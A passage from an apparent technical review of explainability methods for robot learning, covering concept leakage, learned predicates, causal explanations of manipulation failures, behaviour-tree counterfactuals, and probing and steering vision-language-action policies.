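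Suppose that a network judges paths through the single concept "near a glass". It puts out 0.91 when a path passes a glass and 0.94 when there is also a napkin. An operator reads both numbers as "yes, near a glass". The next layer can treat everything above 0.925 differently, and the decision then depends on the napkin without any word for it. The usual definition of this uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the decision if

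I(predicted concept; decision) > I(true concept; decision)

The concept can also leak information about other concepts. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.94, but binary concepts still leak, though less (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). For instance, a network can output "glass" in a few cases where there is only a napkin.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from photographs of people, in which a model used the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, because this helped it to predict "male". Leakage like this does not lower accuracy, so the usual tests miss it. Two more specific tests appear in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026):

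- Shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels now carry no information about the images, so a model that still predicts the right answer must be getting its information some other way.
- Replace all the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something beyond the concepts.

One of the models tested, which learns its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly. Another showed no sign of leakage.

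A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much information about the decision leaked into the concepts of four types of model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.05, and two richer designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it makes its decision from the image and bypasses its concepts, so they don't explain the decision.

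Most of this literature treats leakage as a fault. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it makes a model harder to interpret and to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because a model can do without leakage only if its concepts contain everything the decision needs, which they rarely do in practice. A classifier with no concept for scales cannot identify reptiles reliably unless the missing information gets through some other way. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. Its training method encourages benign leakage by teaching the model to make good decisions when a person has set all the concepts to their true values. Critics object that leaky models cannot be fully explained, but the paper notes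 that no model with an incomplete set of concepts can be.

Espinosa Zarlenga lists extra unlabelled coordinates as a source of leakage, and the pressing robot's free coordinates are an example. The defence is convincing when the aim is to correct a robot, because the operator can tolerate some unnamed variation if changing "hard" to "soft" reliably produces a soft press. It is weaker when the aim is to find the habits that Angelov and colleagues looked for. A preference that the teacher never noticed has no label. If the model has learned it, it is in the free coordinates or has leaked into a labelled one, and training that protects corrections does not reveal it.

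### Symbols that nobody taught

A system that discovers its own symbols might find such a preference, because nobody has to think of the word first. An early example, *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019), presents a method that extracts logical predicates from unlabelled images. A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false, such as OnTable(toy). Hristov and colleagues report that Asai openly gives up interpretability for the possibility of greater autonomy. A planner can use the resulting symbols, but an operator can't know what they mean.

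A discovered symbol can be easy to check even if it has no name. Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *From explanation to synthesis*, had a PR2 inspect four coloured blocks and a toy duck in a fixed order, reversing direction at the duck. Their software explains the demonstration as a series of simple controllers, each of which drives the joints towards one goal position, and then groups similar controllers together. It produced five symbols, while a standard method that describes movements with linear equations needed 15. The operator can see each symbol's goal as a point in the camera image. But the search for goals uses a saliency map and assumes that whatever is salient attracts the arm. Burke and colleagues warn that this is unlikely to work where objects repel the arm, as in collision avoidance, and keeping away from a glass is a task of that kind.

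Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, have made it possible to discover symbols that already have names. The method pix2pred, from Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the images from each demonstration, taken before and after every skill, and proposes predicates. In most of the tasks it proposed more than 100.
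2. The same model judges whether each predicate is true or false in each image.
3. A search adds predicates one at a time and keeps those that best help a planner to reproduce the demonstrations efficiently.

A Spot robot learned to clear and wipe tables from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten. The predicates it kept included IsEraser, OnFloor and JuiceMachineOpen. In new situations, the method produced a correct plan in 15 of 15 cleaning trials and 10 of 15 juicing trials. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 and 5 trials, respectively. Without the third step, the method kept every proposal and failed entirely in the simulated tasks.

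All the failures on the real robot happened because the vision-language model misjudged a predicate in a new scene. The method also doesn't fully check that a predicate means what its name suggests. If NextTo and Touching are both on the list, the search tends to keep the one that the model labels more accurately and that helps with planning, but the operator may distinguish between them differently. People also had to describe every relevant object by hand and supply the robot's skills, including meaningful names for them.

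Wang and colleagues address the misjudged predicates by training a classifier for each predicate on the robot's own data. Their method, UniPred, uses a language model only to predict how each skill affects a predicate. For example, picking something up makes "the hand is empty" false, putting it down makes it true, and pushing a box doesn't change it. A small network then learns to produce outputs that change in this pattern from one image to the next, so nobody has to label the images. If no network can fit the pattern, the prediction was probably wrong, and the language model makes another.

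They compared the two methods on cleaning a cluttered table and retrieving objects from behind obstacles, with 20 demonstrations each. Their version of pix2pred did not come up with key predicates such as HandEmpty, although Athalye and colleagues report that it did so in a simulated burger kitchen. They therefore gave it the correct predicates. The figures are the percentage of new tasks for which each method found a workable plan:

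| Method | Table cleaning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92 | 98 |
| pix2pred, given the correct predicates | 33 | 18 |
| pix2pred, also given some correct true/false values | 73 | 87 |

The comparison is between whole systems, and it used GPT-4o as the vision-language model, which newer models have since overtaken. Still, much of the difficulty lay in linking the words to the pictures, since giving pix2pred some correct values more than doubled its score on both tasks.

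UniPred gains accuracy but loses readability, because it gives its predicates names like P_toy_table_0. An operator can work out that this one probably means "the toy is on the table", since the robot wipes the table only when the predicate is false for every toy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the names of skills and known predicates from the language model's prompt. The success rate on new tasks barely fell, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. Meaningful names speed up the search for useful distinctions, but the planner does about as well without them, so successful planning is not evidence that a predicate means what its name suggests.

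Both methods choose among fixed skills, and the chosen skill determines the movement. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) links planning and movement more closely, using a generative model that samples a movement and the predicate values together. The planner uses the predicates, and the movement is limited only by what the model can generate. But a predicate generated alongside a movement describes it and need not cause it, so the predicate would have to pass the same causal tests as "glass".

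None of these planning systems is likely to learn that a teacher avoids glasses. pix2pred and UniPred learn from the state of the table before and after each skill, and a detour around a glass changes neither state. Even if someone added "well clear of glasses" to the list of candidates, the search would have no basis for keeping it, because the pepper reaches the salt with or without the detour.

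## How can a robot say why it failed?

A failed task usually leaves visible evidence, unlike a detour around a glass, which can't be seen once the pepper has arrived. If a robot tries to stack one cube on another and the upper cube ends up on the table, a camera can show that the attempt failed. A simulator can label hundreds of thousands of attempts automatically because nobody has to judge whether the movement met a teacher's unstated wishes.

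Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro use such labels to produce sentences like "the upper cube was stacked too high". Their software compares the failed attempt with the most similar one that would probably have succeeded, and reports the difference. People usually want this kind of explanation, which is called contrastive.

### Learning what makes a cube fall

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro ran 20,000 simulated trials, 500 at a time. In each trial, a cube with 5-centimetre edges drops onto another. The simulator sets five values at random: the upper cube's offset from centre in each of two horizontal directions (up to 3 centimetres either way), the height of the drop (0.4 to 10 centimetres) and the colours of both cubes. It then records whether the upper cube stays on.

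Choosing values at random rules out hidden common causes. On a real robot, a worn joint might make the arm release the cube both too high and off-centre, so the two errors would be correlated in the data even though neither caused the other. In the simulation, only the random number generator affects the height.

From these trials the researchers learn a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The tables do the work of the equations and noise in a structural causal model. Together they give the probability of any complete set of values:

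P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

Building the network takes three steps:

1. Divide each measurement into intervals that contain equal numbers of trials, five for each horizontal offset and seven for the height.
2. Find the arrows. The Grow-Shrink algorithm tests whether two variables are still related once the values of others are known. It found that both offsets and the height affect the outcome, and that the colours do not.
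3. Fill in the tables. For each combination of offsets and height, count how often the cube stayed on.

There are 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 such combinations, so each probability comes from about 114 trials on average. The typical chance error is then at most 5 percentage points.

### Why "too high"?

In one of the paper's examples, the robot releases the cube 1.5 centimetres off-centre in one direction, from a height of 5 centimetres. The table gives this setting a success probability of 0.58, below the 0.8 that the researchers chose as the threshold for success.

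The software now looks for a better setting by breadth-first search. It tries every setting one step away, then every setting two steps away, and so on, where a step moves one variable into a neighbouring interval. It stops at the first setting above the threshold, so it never proposes three changes where one would do. Here one step is enough:

| Setting | Offset, in cm | Drop height, in cm | Predicted success |
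|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.6 to 1.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.58 |
| One step lower | 0.6 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 0.91 |
| One step towards the centre | −0.6 to 0.6 | 4.5 to 5.9 | Above 0.8 |

The robot explains that it stacked the cube too high, but moving the cube towards the centre would also have worked, so "too far to the side" would have been an equally correct explanation. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that the explanation depends on which variable the search tries first. An operator who hears only "too high" may conclude that the sideways position was fine.

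The search could break a tie like this less arbitrarily by choosing the smaller change in centimetres. The cube has to come down by only half a centimetre to reach the next interval, but has to move sideways by 0.9 centimetres. The search counts every step as equal, even though the size of a step depends on how the researchers divided the measurements. The robot could also report both answers: "From that height, I needed to be closer to the centre, or from that position, I needed to be lower."

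### One failure among thousands

A success probability of 0.58 means that the same drop would have worked more often than not. The table describes thousands of drops like it, but the operator is asking about one cube that fell, and whether it would have stayed on if the robot had released it from lower down.

The two probabilities answer this better than one might expect. Out of 100 drops from the original height, 42 fail. Out of 100 from the lower height, 9 fail. Even if all 9 of those were among the original 42, the other 33 would have succeeded from lower down. The share of failures that the lower height would have prevented is therefore at least

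(0.91 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.79

The robot could truthfully say only that the height probably caused the failure, because the network does not record which small disturbance tipped this cube over.

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, argue that models learned from many past cases are suited to prediction but not to explaining a single, possibly rare, failure. They take a scene in which a simulated car crashed and rerun it with some of the obstacles removed. An explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that still reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The method treats the car's neural network as a black box and assumes there is no randomness, so the same scene always gives the same result.

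Suppose that either of two obstacles would have been enough to cause a crash. The car still crashes if only one is removed, so a tester who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither caused the crash. Under the definition used by Elimelech and colleagues, however, each obstacle is an explanation by itself. The cube search handles such cases by changing several variables together. When the robot dropped a cube from a height of 8 centimetres and 2 centimetres off-centre, the search found a good setting only after changing both the height and the offset, and the explanation named both.

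The cube search finds a change that would have led to success, which helps an operator fix the problem, whereas the car method finds what was enough to cause the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) also builds a separate causal model for each crash, in which every obstacle is either present or removed, and tests whether the outcome stays the same.

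### Glasses, bowls and plates

The second experiment by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro shows what a graph can add when the symbols affect each other. A ball 6.6 centimetres across falls 40 centimetres towards a plate, a bowl or a glass of varying size and colour. After 800,000 simulated drops, the network gives a success rate of 69% for bowls, 59% for plates and 25% for glasses.

In the graph, arrows run from the type of container to its height and diameter, and from these two to success. No arrow runs directly from type to success, so once the height and diameter are known, it makes no difference whether the container is a glass or a bowl. Neither colour nor curvature affects success. An operator who saw only the rates above might conclude that glasses are bad targets, without learning that height and diameter are the reason.

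In one example, the ball misses a container that is 8 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high. The predicted success was 0.19. The search finds a setting with a predicted success of 0.96, where the container is 14 to 17 centimetres wide and slightly shorter. In their explanation, the researchers suggest using a bowl instead of a cup, because a bowl is bigger but not as tall.

No glass in the simulation could meet both conditions, because the simulator scaled each container by a single random factor and kept its proportions. A glass of this shape that was 14 centimetres wide would be 17.5 centimetres high. The search treats width and height as if the robot could adjust them separately, and a person has to notice that the result describes a bowl.

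The fixed proportions also weaken the causal claim. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro argue that random sampling makes every relation they detect causal. This is convincing for the position of the ball and the colour of the container, which the simulator set directly. But the simulator never changed a glass's height without also changing its width, so any separate effect of height can only be estimated by comparing glasses with bowls and plates, which differ in other ways too.

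The algorithm also left four of the links in this graph without a direction. It found that type, height, diameter and curvature were related, but not which caused which, so the researchers set the directions by hand. This was easy because choosing a glass determines its height. In a less familiar task, the right direction may not be obvious.

### From the simulator to a real robot

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the cube network outside the simulator by having two robots with different arms and grippers each stack real cubes 180 times. Each robot tried 36 combinations of offset and height, five times each, and the researchers scored how closely the observed success rates matched the predicted ones. The agreement was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. In the ball-dropping task, which only one of the robots performed, it was 72%.

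Five attempts per combination give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so some of the mismatch is due to chance. But the two robots' results matched each other better (85%) than either matched the simulation, which suggests that the simulation is inaccurate. It overestimated the success rate for high drops. With real cubes, success already declined at a height of 2 or 3.5 centimetres. In the worked example, a robot that followed its explanation and came down to about 4 centimetres might well have failed again.

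The researchers also chose the variables by hand, so if the lower cube stood on a crumb, the robot would still give the height or the offset as the cause. The explanations are about the cube rather than the robot. In *Explainable and Interpretable Methods for Handling Robot Task Failures*, a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, Diehl (2025) distinguishes external accounts of a failure (the plate was misaligned) from internal ones (a sensor was inaccurate). Diehl prefers external accounts because non-experts can follow them and they carry over from one robot to another. However, external accounts do not explain why the arm let go at 5 centimetres, which a technician would need to know.

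The method needs much less labelling than its predecessors. One earlier system learned to describe failures from 2,100 moments in simulated tasks, each labelled with one of six causes. This method only needs the simulator to record success or failure. But the 2022 paper did not test the explanations with users, so it offers no evidence that people could understand or act on them.

### Correcting the action before it fails

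The same search can run before the robot lets go of the cube. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's software looks up the success probability of the planned drop. If it is too low, the search finds the nearest good setting. The robot then moves to the middle of the new interval, and this change also serves as the explanation for the move.

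In 40,000 simulated drops with random offsets, 74% failed without correction and 1.9% with it, so the method prevented 97% of the failures. It also raised false alarms on 42% of the drops that would have succeeded. The researchers consider this acceptable because an unnecessary adjustment is less of a problem than a fallen cube.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks. A robot that can measure and correct its offset could centre every cube, which would probably prevent nearly all the failures without a causal model. The paper compares its method only with making no correction. A causal model should be more useful when there is no obvious ideal setting, or when correcting everything would take too long.

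Towers are harder because a mistake may not have a visible effect until later. The researchers simulated 800,000 attempts to stack three cubes on a fourth and learned one network for the whole sequence. Without correction, 81% of the towers failed. The whole-sequence network reduced this to 20%. But a network trained only on the first drop and applied to each drop in turn reduced it to 18%, with a twentieth of the data.

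The larger network predicted that 98% of all towers would fall, including 91% of those that stood. It was right about 82% of the time, barely better than always predicting a collapse, which would have been right about 81% of the time. Each variable was divided into only a few intervals, and finer ones would have required even more trials.

The larger network's advantage is that it can trace a collapse back to an earlier action. In one example, a real robot placed each of three cubes 1 centimetre further to the right than the one below. Each placement looked fine by itself, and the one-cube network detected no problem, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three attempts. The larger network predicted a success probability of 0.40 for the plan and identified the first cube as the cause. Moving only that cube raised the predicted probability to 0.88, and the tower stood in all three attempts.

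Simple mechanics supports blaming the first cube, even though all three offsets were equal, so this explanation is less arbitrary than "too high". The three upper cubes sit 1, 2 and 3 centimetres to the right of the bottom cube, so their centre of gravity is 2 centimetres to the right, close to the edge at 2.5. Centring the first cube also moves the cubes above it, which brings the centre of gravity back to 1 centimetre. Centring only the third cube on the one below would bring it back to about 1.7.

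### When the failure is in someone's opinion

A robot can also fail by looking incompetent, for example by turning away from its destination for no apparent reason. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a mobile robot that leads a person through a virtual warehouse. Their data are 2,964 eight-second episodes from 60 people, who wore virtual-reality headsets and rated the robot's competence from 1 to 5. The researchers count ratings of 4 and 5 as high.

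The software sorts movements into groups with similar shapes, because they don't fit into intervals as neatly as heights do. It uses ten groups for how the distance to the goal changes and eleven for how the robot turns. The other two causes of competence in the graph, the direction the robot faces at the start and how much it turns in total, are divided into four intervals each.

This makes 10 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 1,760 combinations, or fewer than two episodes for each on average, compared with 114 trials in the cube experiment. The researchers therefore drew the graph by hand and limited the search to combinations with more than five episodes. That minimum is still a weak safeguard, because a movement that people rate highly only 65% of the time would get six high ratings out of six about once in 13 tries, and would then look nearly certain to succeed.

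The search order is also deliberate. The search tries different movements first and considers a different starting direction only if no movement works, because the robot cannot change which way it was facing at the start. This breaks ties better than the arbitrary order in the cube experiment.

The network predicted high and low ratings correctly 83.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best earlier model (81.4%), which also used people's facial expressions. To find out whether the proposed movements looked better, the researchers recruited 80 people online. Each watched 20 videos from above, showing ten scenes with the original movement and the same ten with the new one, in random order. They rated how competent the robot would seem to the person following it:

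| Scenes | Participants | Original movement | New movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network correctly predicted a low rating | 40 | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| Network wrongly predicted a low rating | 40 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Both improvements are far larger than chance would explain. The first is a gain of 1.6 points out of a possible 4. Diehl and colleagues describe it as an 83% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. Even in the second group, the original movements scored below the middle of the scale, so the network's predictions there may have been less wrong than the single original rating suggested.

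The study does not show how much of the gain comes from causal reasoning. The new movements mostly take the robot straight towards its goal, and the researchers did not compare them with a simple rule of driving straight to the goal. The graph leaves out walls and pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenes the new movement headed for a wall. This omission could also lead the network to identify the wrong cause. If a pedestrian blocks the way, the robot may turn aside and the follower may grow impatient, and the network would attribute the impatience to the turn rather than to the pedestrian.

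The videos could not show how the follower would have reacted, because the researchers reused the follower's original path, so in some scenes the robot seems to run away from the person it is guiding. Participants also received no explanations. They judged whether the robot moved better, so their answers are evidence about the search but don't show whether anyone understood why the first movement was poor.

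### Explaining a sequence of decisions

A robot can fail for physical reasons, as when a cube falls, or because it chose the wrong action. Many robots choose actions with a behaviour tree, a diagram of checks and actions that the software works through from left to right. Some branches stop at the first step that fails, and others stop at the first that succeeds.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how to turn a behaviour tree into a causal model automatically. For each step, the model has one variable for whether the step ran and another for how it ended, plus a third for the chosen action if the step involves a choice. The model also has variables for facts about the world, and it adds a new copy of a fact's variable whenever the robot may have changed that fact. These copies keep the causal graph free of cycles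 when an action depends on a fact and then changes it.

The user's question takes the form "Why A and not B?". The software uses a record of past events to restore the moment in question, then changes one earlier variable at a time to see whether B follows. If no single change leads to B, it tries pairs, then larger groups. In the paper's example, a robot gives someone a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A carer asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The robot answers that the person's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

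This search returns every answer of the smallest size, whereas the search for cubes stops at the first answer. What the user hears therefore no longer depends on the order of the search, but the list is longer. In a simulated version of the memory exercise, the search returned about ten explanations on average and up to 37. Many can be part of the same causal chain. For instance, a step may not have run because a check failed, and the check failed because the person was not paying attention. The software would list both reasons, although most listeners need only one.

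To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one trait of the simulated person, such as memory or attention, and used the software to explain the first resulting difference in the robot's behaviour. In all 196 runs where the behaviour changed, its explanation included the altered trait. The search took half a second on average. In tests with randomly generated trees, the software also found the altered variable in all 687 cases where behaviour changed.

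These perfect scores show that the search works as designed, but they are not evidence about real people. The researchers gave the causal model the same rules that drove the simulation, so the search could always find the right answer. The scoring also did not penalize long lists. Two small language models, given the same information, named the altered trait in 6% to 53% of their explanations. Much stronger models now exist, and in half of these tests the prompt allowed only one reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do today.

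The method also needs someone to supply the causal relations between facts about the world, such as how confusion affects engagement. Everything must also be deterministic, so that the same situation always leads to the same result. Fixing the random numbers in advance made the simulation deterministic, but nobody can fix a person's behaviour this way.

Uncertainty matters most when the robot is wrong about the world. Suppose the person doing the exercise frowned in concentration, and the software mistook this for frustration. "I stopped because your frustration was 0.8" correctly reports what led to the decision, but it presents a mistaken belief as a fact. In *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (2026), Love, Andriella and Alenyà propose that the robot say "I thought you were frustrated", which tells the person what to correct. They also want explanations to mention the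 robot's confidence when it influenced a choice, and to say "most likely" about uncertain outcomes.

All three are plans for future work. Love and colleagues suggest using causal Bayesian networks and learning the probabilities in simulation, as Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did. This will probably be difficult, because simulated cubes matched real ones only about 70% of the time in the cube experiments, and a person's frustration is much harder to simulate than a falling cube.

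## Can large generative robot policies be explained in symbols?

The Edinburgh model described a path with two numbers, so Angelov and colleagues could plot random paths on a two-dimensional map and see which regions were valid. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into long sequences of arm movements, has no such map and no labelled part that stands for "glass". It also doesn't judge whether a movement is valid, so pasting a glass into its camera image can show whether the arm moves differently, but not whether the operator would approve. The experiment does, however, test the policy that drives the robot rather than a surrogate.

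*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a model with billions of weights that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When the basket is moved five centimetres to the left, the robot puts the soup on the floor. On the training layout, "It puts the soup in the basket" and a list of coordinates both described the robot's behaviour correctly. The example of the glass and the napkin showed the same problem.

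### How the models produce actions

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these systems into three parts. One part encodes the camera images, a second combines them with the instruction, and a third produces the movements. The second part is usually a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet.

Some models generate movements much as a language model generates words. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and encodes an action as seven tokens, each representing one bin. Other models generate many actions at once. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate network called the action expert produces a chunk of 50 actions using flow matching.

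In training, flow matching mixes a demonstrated action x₁ with random noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The network takes the mixture, the images and the instruction as input and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which leads from the noise to the action. If the noise is −3 and the demonstrated action is 5, the velocity is 8, and the mixture is −1 a quarter of the way from noise to action. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps.

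Such a model can produce different actions for the same table when it starts from different random noise, so it can move the arm past a glass on either side. This also makes its actions harder to explain. If an operator asks why the arm went left rather than right, the true answer may be that the random starting point led there.

### Fitting a formula from outside

One way to explain such a policy is to ignore its insides and look for a readable rule that fits its behaviour. Signal temporal logic is a language for such rules. It builds statements about a whole run from measurable conditions, using F for "eventually" and G for "always". For the pepper shaker, a formula could be

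F( distance to salt < 5 cm ) ∧ G( distance to glass > 20 cm )

The task requires that the pepper comes within 5 centimetres of the salt at some point (F) and (∧) that the arm always (G) stays more than 20 centimetres from the glass. Each run gets a robustness score based on the margins by which it meets or misses these conditions. F takes the largest margin over time, G takes the smallest, and ∧ takes the smaller of the two results. If the pepper gets no closer than 2 centimetres to the salt and the arm gets no closer than 24 centimetres to the glass, the margins are 3 and 4, so the score is 3. If the arm instead came within 15 centimetres of the glass, the score would be −5.

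Researchers have long inferred temporal formulas from examples. The 2021 work on Bayesian specification inference used demonstrations, and others have used decision trees to find a formula that separates two sets of runs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) add weights that show how much each condition matters. They start with eight or ten candidate conditions, train the weights to tell the policy's runs from other runs, and repeatedly delete the smallest weights until a short formula remains. The formula always has an "eventually" part for the task and an "always" part for the constraints.

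The tests of the method used small policies in three simulated environments, with 500 runs of each policy and 500 of a robot moving at random. The formulas distinguished the policy's runs from the random ones 87% to 99% of the time. For a robot that had to reach a goal while something chased it, seven of ten training runs produced the formula "eventually reach the goal, and never touch the chaser". The other three produced different formulas, so the explanation an operator receives depends partly on chance.

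For a robot arm pushing a block past an obstacle, the method correctly found "eventually the block is at the target", but it missed "never touch the obstacle". Yuasa and colleagues think the gripper touched the obstacle too rarely in the data. The formula describes what distinguishes the policy from random movement, and avoiding the obstacle doesn't distinguish them if random movement seldom hits it.

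Random movement is also an odd foil, since operators don't ask why the robot didn't move at random. A better comparison set would contain the runs the operator had expected, such as the arm going straight to the salt. The distance to the glass would then stand out. The researchers tried one other comparison set, in which the policy took its least likely actions, and got similar results.

The word "always" needs care as well. A strict minimum is hard to train with, so the method replaces it with an average that leans towards the smallest margins:

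Σ r_t exp(−r_t/σ) / Σ exp(−r_t/σ)

Here r_t is the margin at time t, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and σ is 0.5 in the experiments. If a condition holds by 0.5 at 99 moments and fails by 0.5 at one, the strict minimum is −0.5, but this average is about 0.43, so the condition counts as always true. An operator who read "always stays clear of the glass" would not expect the exception. A smaller σ brings the average closer to the strict minimum but makes training less stable, so checking the finished formula against the recorded runs with the strict definition would be safer.

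The formula is correlational, so if a napkin lies beside every glass, "stays clear of napkins" fits as well as "stays clear of glasses". The designers chose the conditions, though an operator could understand most of them and suggest others. Because the method needs only recorded runs and measured distances, it could also describe a vision-language-action model. Someone would still have to measure the distance to everything that might matter.

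### Reading and altering the inside

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a chosen feature from a model's internal activations:

prediction = w · x + b

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted probes to four models and could read the position of the robot's hand from all of them. They then used the probes to change behaviour. If the prediction is outside the desired range, the software adds the smallest vector that brings it to the edge:

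u = (target − prediction) w / ‖w‖²

For example, if w = (3, 4), raising the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 requires u = (0.06, 0.08), because 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The robot's other weights do not change.

The researchers applied this to choices that matter to a user, such as whether π0.5 picks up a full coffee mug by the handle or puts a finger in the coffee. The wine bottle task was a simulation with 100 runs, and the others used a real robot with 50 runs per method. The figures are the percentage of runs with the preferred choice:

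| Object | Preferred choice | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle | Hold the base, not the top | 28 | 40 | 73 |
| Coffee mug | Hold the handle, not the rim | 14 | 46 | 74 |
| Item for a blender | Banana, not metal fork | 52 | 40 | 100 |
| Bowl for an oven | Glass, not plastic | 48 | 62 | 100 |

The symbols come from the operator, who labels the runs as "handle" or "rim". The researchers fitted the probes for the real robot to only the 50 unmodified runs, and just seven of those in the mug task used the handle.

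The experiment shows that pushing the activations in this direction causes the robot to grasp the handle. It does not explain why the unmodified robot chose the rim, which is what the operator asked. Finding that out would require changing the mug, its position or the instruction, and seeing whether the probe's prediction and the grasp change together.

A successful probe proves even less without such a test. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the activations of every language-using model they studied, but this information often did not affect the model's behaviour. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

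A sparse autoencoder looks for features without using labels, so it may find some that nobody thought to label for a probe. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero at any moment. The aim is for each number to have a single meaning. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) converts 4,096 activations from OpenVLA into 32,768 features, about 64 of which are active at a time.

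In a language model, researchers can guess a feature's meaning from the text that activates it. A robot policy outputs movements, so Jin and colleagues tie features to events in the robot's motion:

1. Mark the moments where the path of the robot's hand bends so much that straight lines between the marks would no longer fit it.
2. Group similar moments across runs of the same task, such as those just before a grasp.
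3. Rank features by how sharply their activity jumps, rises or falls at these moments.
4. Switch off the top features one at a time and run the robot again.

The unaltered OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of runs. Switching off one of the event features reduced this to 48.8% on average, compared with about 64% for features that were merely very active. Switching off randomly chosen features made no difference. In OpenVLA, then, the timing of a feature's activity provides information about its importance that the amount of activity does not. Timing did not help in this way in π0.5, where switching off almost any top-ranked feature in the action expert brought success close to zero, regardless of the ranking method, and switching off single features in the vision-language part had little effect.

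A fall in success shows that a feature is needed, but not what it means. A second experiment produced effects that were easier to interpret. Multiplying one feature of π0.5 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and it still completed all 30 runs. Another feature added 7.2 centimetres on a different task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 runs. "Lift higher" describes a way of moving that an operator could ask for, much like "soft". But the first feature came from a random sample, not from the event ranking, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to features that people would find useful.

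This method might detect the detour around a glass, because a detour is a bend in the path, and it would then find features that become active at the bend. It could not determine whether those features respond to the glass, the napkin or the movement itself. A vision-language model's caption for the event, such as "moves around glass", would not settle this either, so someone would still have to remove the glass to find out.

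### What happens when one run's activations replace another's

Grant and colleagues replaced whole layers of activations instead of single features. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the model while it was processing a different scene and instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the current one 99.6% of the time. The figures for two other models were 52.1% (SmolVLA) and 57.0% (GR00T N1.5).

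Copied activations made a real robot arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never performed that task without them. The researchers then moved that task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed its hand on air or whatever else was there. They conclude that the model stores a motor program tied to positions in the workspace, and that this explains why small layout changes make such policies fail.

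The experiment supports the first half of this claim better than the second. In the simulated tests, the researchers copied activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Any controller must turn "the red block" into coordinates before the arm can move, so we would expect to find coordinates just before the output. Copying into these layers also overwrites whatever the model has computed about the new scene. The test on the real arm used the same layers, but without the copying the policy went to the moved object, so the model did take the object's position into account in that test.

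The failures on changed layouts are real, and Grant and colleagues cite other benchmarks where they occurred. But to show that a stored program causes them, one would have to examine a run where the basket has moved and the unaltered model fails, and find the layer at which the old position enters.

### Changing what the policy sees and reads

Interventions on the inputs come closest to what Angelov and colleagues did with their pasted glasses. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured which inputs a robot needs at each stage of a task. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements in chunks of eight. They used 30 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where a robot arm moves household objects.

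The policy has four inputs: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the robot's own position and the instruction. The software divides a successful run into three to six phases at points where the motion changes. It then repeats the run but replaces some inputs in some phases, using an average image for a camera or an empty string for the instruction. The simulation continues from the resulting state, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

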